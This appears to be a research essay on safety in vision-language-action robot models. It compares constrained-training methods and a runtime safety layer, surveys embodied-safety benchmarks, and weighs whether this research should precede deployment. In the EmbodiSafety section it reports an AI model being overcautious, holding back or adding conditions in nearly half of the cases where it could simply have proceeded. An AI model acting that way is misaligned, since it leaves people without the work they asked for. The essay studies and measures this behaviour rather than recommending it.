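SafeVLA's ordinary success rates were 86.5% for navigation and 63.7% for fetch, but around a third of its navigation successes and nearly half of its fetch successes probably included at least one violation. Training without a safety mechanism did worse, with violation-free success rates of 45% for navigation and 15% for fetch.

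ShieldVLA's average cost reduction is 57% in the abstract, but the table's figures give about 55% when the costs are summed, or 47% when each environment counts equally. The advantage is smallest on Safety-CHORES navigation, where ShieldVLA's cost was only 0.38 lower than SafeVLA's and had a standard deviation of 0.23 across three training runs.

A further experiment on the TurtleBot task helps explain the gains. The team kept the new critic but used it in a Lagrangian penalty. Cost fell to 7.80, close to ShieldVLA's 6.90 and well below SafeVLA's 14.6, but clean success was only 33%, compared with 54% for ShieldVLA. The new critic seems to account for most of the reduction in collisions, while switching between the two objectives lets the robot get more done.

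ShieldVLA doesn't fully answer the objection to averages. The weight its training gives to safety still rises and falls with the average safety cost per attempt, and its robot still committed more than five violations per fetch attempt. The theory behind the critic assumes exact values, but the trained critic estimates them from images and limited experience. The team therefore describes its safety claims as empirical rather than formal.

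### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* addresses another weakness of SafeVLA, its need for a simulator that can count violations. It trains a video model on 1,500 recorded attempts for each group of four tasks, and half of those attempts include collisions. The robot's policy then practises using the video model's predictions. The policy generates 16 candidate attempts for each situation, and training favours those that do better than the 16 as a whole on a score that rewards predicted success and penalises predicted contact. A Lagrange multiplier sets the balance between the two, much as in SafeVLA.

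The researchers also applied SafeVLA's method to OpenVLA-OFT, the robot model that SafeDojo starts from. This tests whether the method works beyond SPOC. With obstacles placed near the target, as in training, SafeVLA completed 45.00% of attempts without a collision, compared with 39.00% for the starting model, 39.88% for reinforcement learning on task reward alone, and 53.25% for SafeDojo. With obstacles in unfamiliar positions along the arm's path, the two safety methods performed almost equally, at 49.62% for SafeDojo and 49.50% for SafeVLA.

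Safety training reduced task success more clearly here than in the original experiments. On the longest tasks with obstacles near the target, SafeVLA's overall success rate was 38%, compared with 49% for training on reward alone. The clean success rates were about the same, at 31.0% for SafeVLA and 31.5% for reward alone.

The team then tested the policies on physical Franka arms, running each policy ten times on each of five tasks with a box in the way. SafeDojo completed 35 of its 50 trials without touching the box. SafeVLA completed 18, reward-only training 7 and the starting model 5. Fifty trials is a small sample, but it is much better evidence than the original demonstration that SafeVLA's kind of training carries over to hardware. That evidence doesn't extend to a mobile robot in a cluttered home.

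SafeDojo also limits only an average, and its definition of cost allows brief collisions. The cost of an attempt is the mean of its 16 highest predicted contact probabilities, with a limit of 0.2. A robot that was certain to touch an obstacle for three steps, and otherwise had no risk of contact, would have a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19. It could do this on every attempt and stay within the limit.

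*ShieldVLA*, *SafeDojo* and the original paper all found that SafeVLA's training reduces collisions but that many attempts still include at least one. The rankings in *ShieldVLA* and *SafeDojo* are less reliable than this shared finding, because each team ran SafeVLA itself and had more reason to get the best out of its own method.

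## Should this research start before robots are widely deployed?

Zhang and colleagues call the safety of VLAs an urgent problem, but they never set out in one place why the work should come before wide deployment. The argument has to be assembled from their paper and from later work:

1. General-purpose robot models are approaching ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues say only that VLAs could develop into generalist robot policies. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey, goes further and describes VLAs spreading from laboratories into driving, healthcare and manufacturing.
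2. Training a robot to complete tasks doesn't make it safe. This is the central claim of Zhang and colleagues, who write that even the most advanced VLAs had not made safety an explicit part of their design.
3. Safety training for chatbots doesn't carry over to physical action. Zhang and colleagues say that physical risks make the problem much more complex. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose authors include SafeVLA's Yaodong Yang, adds that text-based safeguards alone can't verify that an action respects physical limits.
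4. Physical accidents can be irreversible and are expensive to collect, so researchers should look for them in simulation first. Zhang and colleagues make the point about cost, and both surveys make the one about irreversibility.
5. Safety methods take time to mature. Zhang and colleagues don't argue for this, but the conclusion depends on it. If a developer could make a finished robot safe in a few weeks, nobody would need to start years ahead, even if everything else on the list were true.

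### How close are the robots?

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA it offers to its robotics partners. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquids. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task.

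The model also controlled a humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

This was a proof of concept for one task, and the companies didn't disclose how many attempts it involved or whether the robot kept pace with the line. The published figure also leaves out anything the robot hit or dropped. Sorting brackets is very different from tidying a stranger's kitchen, and *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) notes that VLAs are often brittle in unfamiliar surroundings.

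The speed of the preparation may matter more than the 96%. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, the journalist 宋 (2026) reported that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of additional training had improved performance considerably, and that performance fell only slightly on the real production line. The trial is some evidence that a robot can go from the laboratory to a workplace quickly once a customer wants it, but only weak evidence that general-purpose robots are already in wide use.

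### Success without safety

The second premise has the most direct evidence. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame and the University of Pennsylvania, 2026) tested 24 VLAs on two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (mostly tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchens). It kept the original tasks and definitions of success and added eight kinds of safety rule. A robot breaks a rule if, for example, it presses on something with more than 200 newtons of force, moves an unrelated object by more than 5 mm or tilts what it is carrying by more than 15°. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

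On LIBERO, the fifteen policies with average success rates above 90% still broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of attempts. In the kitchens, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes included a violation. Five of the kitchen policies faced the same starting conditions, which makes them easy to compare:

| Policy | Success | Attempts with no violation | Successful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
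| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 24.6% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 30.4% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 31.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

Success nearly doubles from the first row to the last, while the share of attempts with no violation stays at about half. Safety got worse on SafeVLA's fetch task, where training FLaRe for success alone tripled violations compared with the model it started from.

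Competence does seem to make robots somewhat safer. Across 18,000 of the attempts that Fan and colleagues scored, 58% of failures included a violation, compared with 22% of successes. Their rules are also strict enough to count minor contact, such as nudging a salt shaker 5 mm. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy broke a rule, which may reflect the task or the rule more than the robots. On average, only 4.5% of kitchen attempts succeeded but included a severe violation, such as a contact force of 400 newtons or the arm hitting itself.

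The simulator may also misjudge forces, but in a small trial with a physical arm, 4 of 26 successful attempts were still unsafe. So robots can complete tasks unsafely, although the size of the gap between success and safe success depends heavily on where researchers set the thresholds.

### What carries over from chatbots?

Many robots divide the work between a planner, which decides on the steps, and a controller, which carries them out. In the Mercedes trial, Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Planners are often language models or closely related models, so a chatbot's safety training is most likely to help there.

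In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as planners. Their benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 tasks based on household-task datasets, a database of social norms and injury records from US emergency departments. For each task, the model receives a goal, a description of the scene and a list of possible actions. Some actions are dangerous under certain conditions, which the model has to work out itself. For example, if a robot has to put down a knife near a child, leaving it on the table and shutting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but only the drawer is safe. A program then checks whether the model's plan works and whether it triggers a danger.

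On the 1,044 tasks in the hard set, Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but produced a dangerous one 28.3% of the time. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning both found workable plans for more than 99% of tasks. Of those plans, 81.4% of GPT-5's were safe, compared with 56.7% of DeepSeek's.

The study also measured how often a model avoided danger regardless of whether its plan worked. The share of tasks a model completed safely was close to a simple product:

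safe completion ≈ workable plans × danger avoidance

Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 26.8 percentage points in workable plans but only 4.5 points in danger avoidance. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

These rates probably overstate the danger in everyday use, because the hard set consists of tasks that a panel of seven models had struggled with. The models also date from November 2025 and worked from written descriptions instead of images.

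*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on images of generated scenes. A model had to choose a type of response (such as proceeding, refusing or taking precautions), identify any risk and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 never agreed to a harmful request, but it got the whole decision right in only 56.1% of the single-image tasks. It was more likely to be too cautious than too permissive. It held back or added conditions in 49.2% of the cases where it could simply have proceeded, and went ahead in 4.6% of the cases that called for some intervention.

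The models tested in *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tended to make the opposite mistake, approving dangerous instructions. Each test pairs one picture with two ordinary instructions, such as lighting a candle on a coffee table and lighting one on a windowsill beside the curtains. On average, the 13 main models approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but caught only 30.1% of the dangerous ones. These models were older than Opus 5.5, which may explain some of the difference, but the test format probably matters too, because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro was even more cautious than Opus 5.5 on EmbodiSafety.

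Refusing harmful requests therefore seems to carry over to robots quite well. 凤凰网 reports a similar result from DeepMind's new ASIMOV-Jailbreak test, in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts to get around a robot's safety rules with disguised requests. But refusal training doesn't help when a robot carries out a harmless instruction unsafely, for example by scattering billiard balls on its way to a bowl, so the third premise looks right for the hazards SafeVLA addresses.

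### Learning from simulated accidents

Cui and colleagues point out that safety-critical events are rare in recordings of robots and unsafe or impractical to stage physically. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports looking for these events deliberately in simulation. They trained a navigation policy with the same constraint as SafeVLA, in simplified one-room scenes without the hazards. In the full test, it averaged 5.01 violations per attempt, nearly three times as many as SafeVLA, and its success rate was 22 percentage points lower. The experiment removed the additional rooms and the hazards together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but it shows that the constraint achieves much less without suitable training scenes.

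However, Poria and colleagues warn that performance in simulation often correlates poorly with real-world performance, because simulators miss details such as reflections, surface textures and the stiffness of a robot's joints.

The irreversibility argument also fits SafeVLA less well than it first appears. Most of the violations SafeVLA prevents are bumps, and a bumped wall seldom needs more than repainting. The irreversible harm that matters most is injury to people, but neither SafeVLA's rules nor SafeVLA-Bench includes people. The case for simulation is strongest for accidents that these simulators don't yet include.

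### How long does a safety method take?

Constrained learning took more than five years to get from OpenAI's simple environments of 2019 to SafeVLA, which is slow compared with the few weeks of training that Cardenas described. In 2026, SafeVLA's successor, ShieldVLA, still completed only about half of its fetch attempts without a violation.

But Fan and colleagues also made an existing VLA safer with very little data. They recorded 1,600 attempts by π0.5, a widely used model, and found 607 pairs of successful attempts from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe. They then trained the model to prefer the safe attempt in each pair. The share of attempts with no violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

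This suggests the safety training can come late. The training worked because the team already had rules for telling a safe success from an unsafe one, and a simulator to apply them in. Deciding what counts as harm and building scenes that provoke it seem to take longer, and both can start before the final robot exists.

### Would early work study the wrong robots?

A natural objection to starting now is that the findings may not apply to the robots that are eventually deployed. SafeVLA's small model chooses from a short list of fixed movements, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moves a humanoid's arms and hands. A robot sold in a few years may differ from both.

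Some of SafeVLA has already carried over to a different robot. Zhang and colleagues report fewer violations and stable success when they applied the method to several other starting models, but this test is limited because those models also ran in simulated homes. The SafeDojo team ran a better test by applying the method to OpenVLA-OFT and then running trials on physical arms. The training procedure may well remain useful after SPOC is replaced, but the list of forbidden objects and the limit of 20% of FLaRe's safety cost probably won't, so early researchers gain little by perfecting them.

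### Adding safety afterwards

Another objection is that developers can leave the VLA unchanged and add a runtime safety layer, a separate mechanism that checks or corrects the robot's actions while it operates. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one called AEGIS and argues that retraining methods such as SafeVLA require too much computation and are hard to apply to existing models.

AEGIS first uses a vision-language model to name the obstacle most likely to get in the way. It locates that object with a detector and depth cameras, then fits one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the robot's gripper. The distance between the two is h. At each step, the layer replaces the VLA's action u_VLA with the closest action u that satisfies a limit:

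minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

The left side of the limit is the rate at which the gap changes, so the robot has to slow down as it gets closer. With a gap of 5 cm, the gripper can approach at up to 50 cm per second. At 1 cm, the maximum is 10 cm per second, and at zero the gripper can't approach at all. If the VLA's action already satisfies the limit, the layer leaves it unchanged. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

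Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 on 1,600 simulated attempts with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. With full control of the arm, including rotation, the results were:

| Measure | π0.5 alone | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with no collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Success, all tasks | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Success, long tasks | 54.3% | 46.3% |

That is a large improvement for a method that needs no training. AEGIS also comes with a proof that the gripper won't hit the obstacle, but 31% of attempts ended in a collision of some kind. The proof assumes that the system perceives the obstacle perfectly, but the system sometimes picked the wrong object or underestimated the obstacle's size. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

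The drop on long tasks may have a different cause. Hu and colleagues observed that the safety layer can push the robot into positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the model may behave erratically. They recommend training on more data from those positions. Adding a safety layer can therefore create a need for more training, which developers may discover late if they add the layer at the end.

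AEGIS is a good argument against relying on retraining alone, but a much weaker one for delaying this research, because AEGIS is itself early research and its perception failures will also take time to fix. Feng and colleagues recommend combining training with runtime checks and hardware safeguards.

### Standards and commercial incentives

Robot engineers already have safety methods. Feng and colleagues describe standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, which aim to prevent harm from hardware failures and software faults through systematic hazard analysis. ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that work alongside people, lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. A sceptic could reasonably say that household robots need this kind of engineering more than they need a new branch of AI alignment.

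Robots certainly need the existing safety standards. A force limit protects a person however badly the model behaves, and nothing in SafeVLA does that. But a robot can stay within every force limit, with all its parts working properly, and still leave a knife where a child can reach it. Researchers have started to build on the standards to cover such cases. Lu and colleagues derived their hazard categories from a machinery standard, a fire code, food-hygiene principles and the international system for classifying chemicals, and Fan and colleagues based their 200-newton limit on ISO/TS 15066.

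Firms also have their own reasons to prevent collisions. Customers will return a household robot that breaks dishes, and a factory won't keep a humanoid that jams the line. Public research on ordinary bumps might therefore add little to what companies would do anyway. Their incentives aren't perfect, though, because the usual benchmarks reward only success. Fan and colleagues write that "Nothing in current training or evaluation penalizes an unsafe path to the goal". That fairly describes most leaderboards, but it is too strong as a general claim because SafeVLA does penalize unsafe paths.

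Commercial pressure to prevent a harm is probably weakest when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, or when nobody would notice it in a product demonstration. DESPITE includes several such dangers, including privacy violations and a delivery robot that interrupts a church service. They made up 18.4% of the tasks on which models most easily stayed safe and 40.0% of those on which they found it hardest. The plans were shorter than for physical dangers, averaging 4.3 actions rather than 5.2, so the difficulty lay in recognising the problem. Zhang, Qu and colleagues point out that a robot can use a sensor to detect a spill or a collision, but not a lack of consent. None of SafeVLA's five rules covers this kind of harm, and independent researchers may have more to add here than on collisions.
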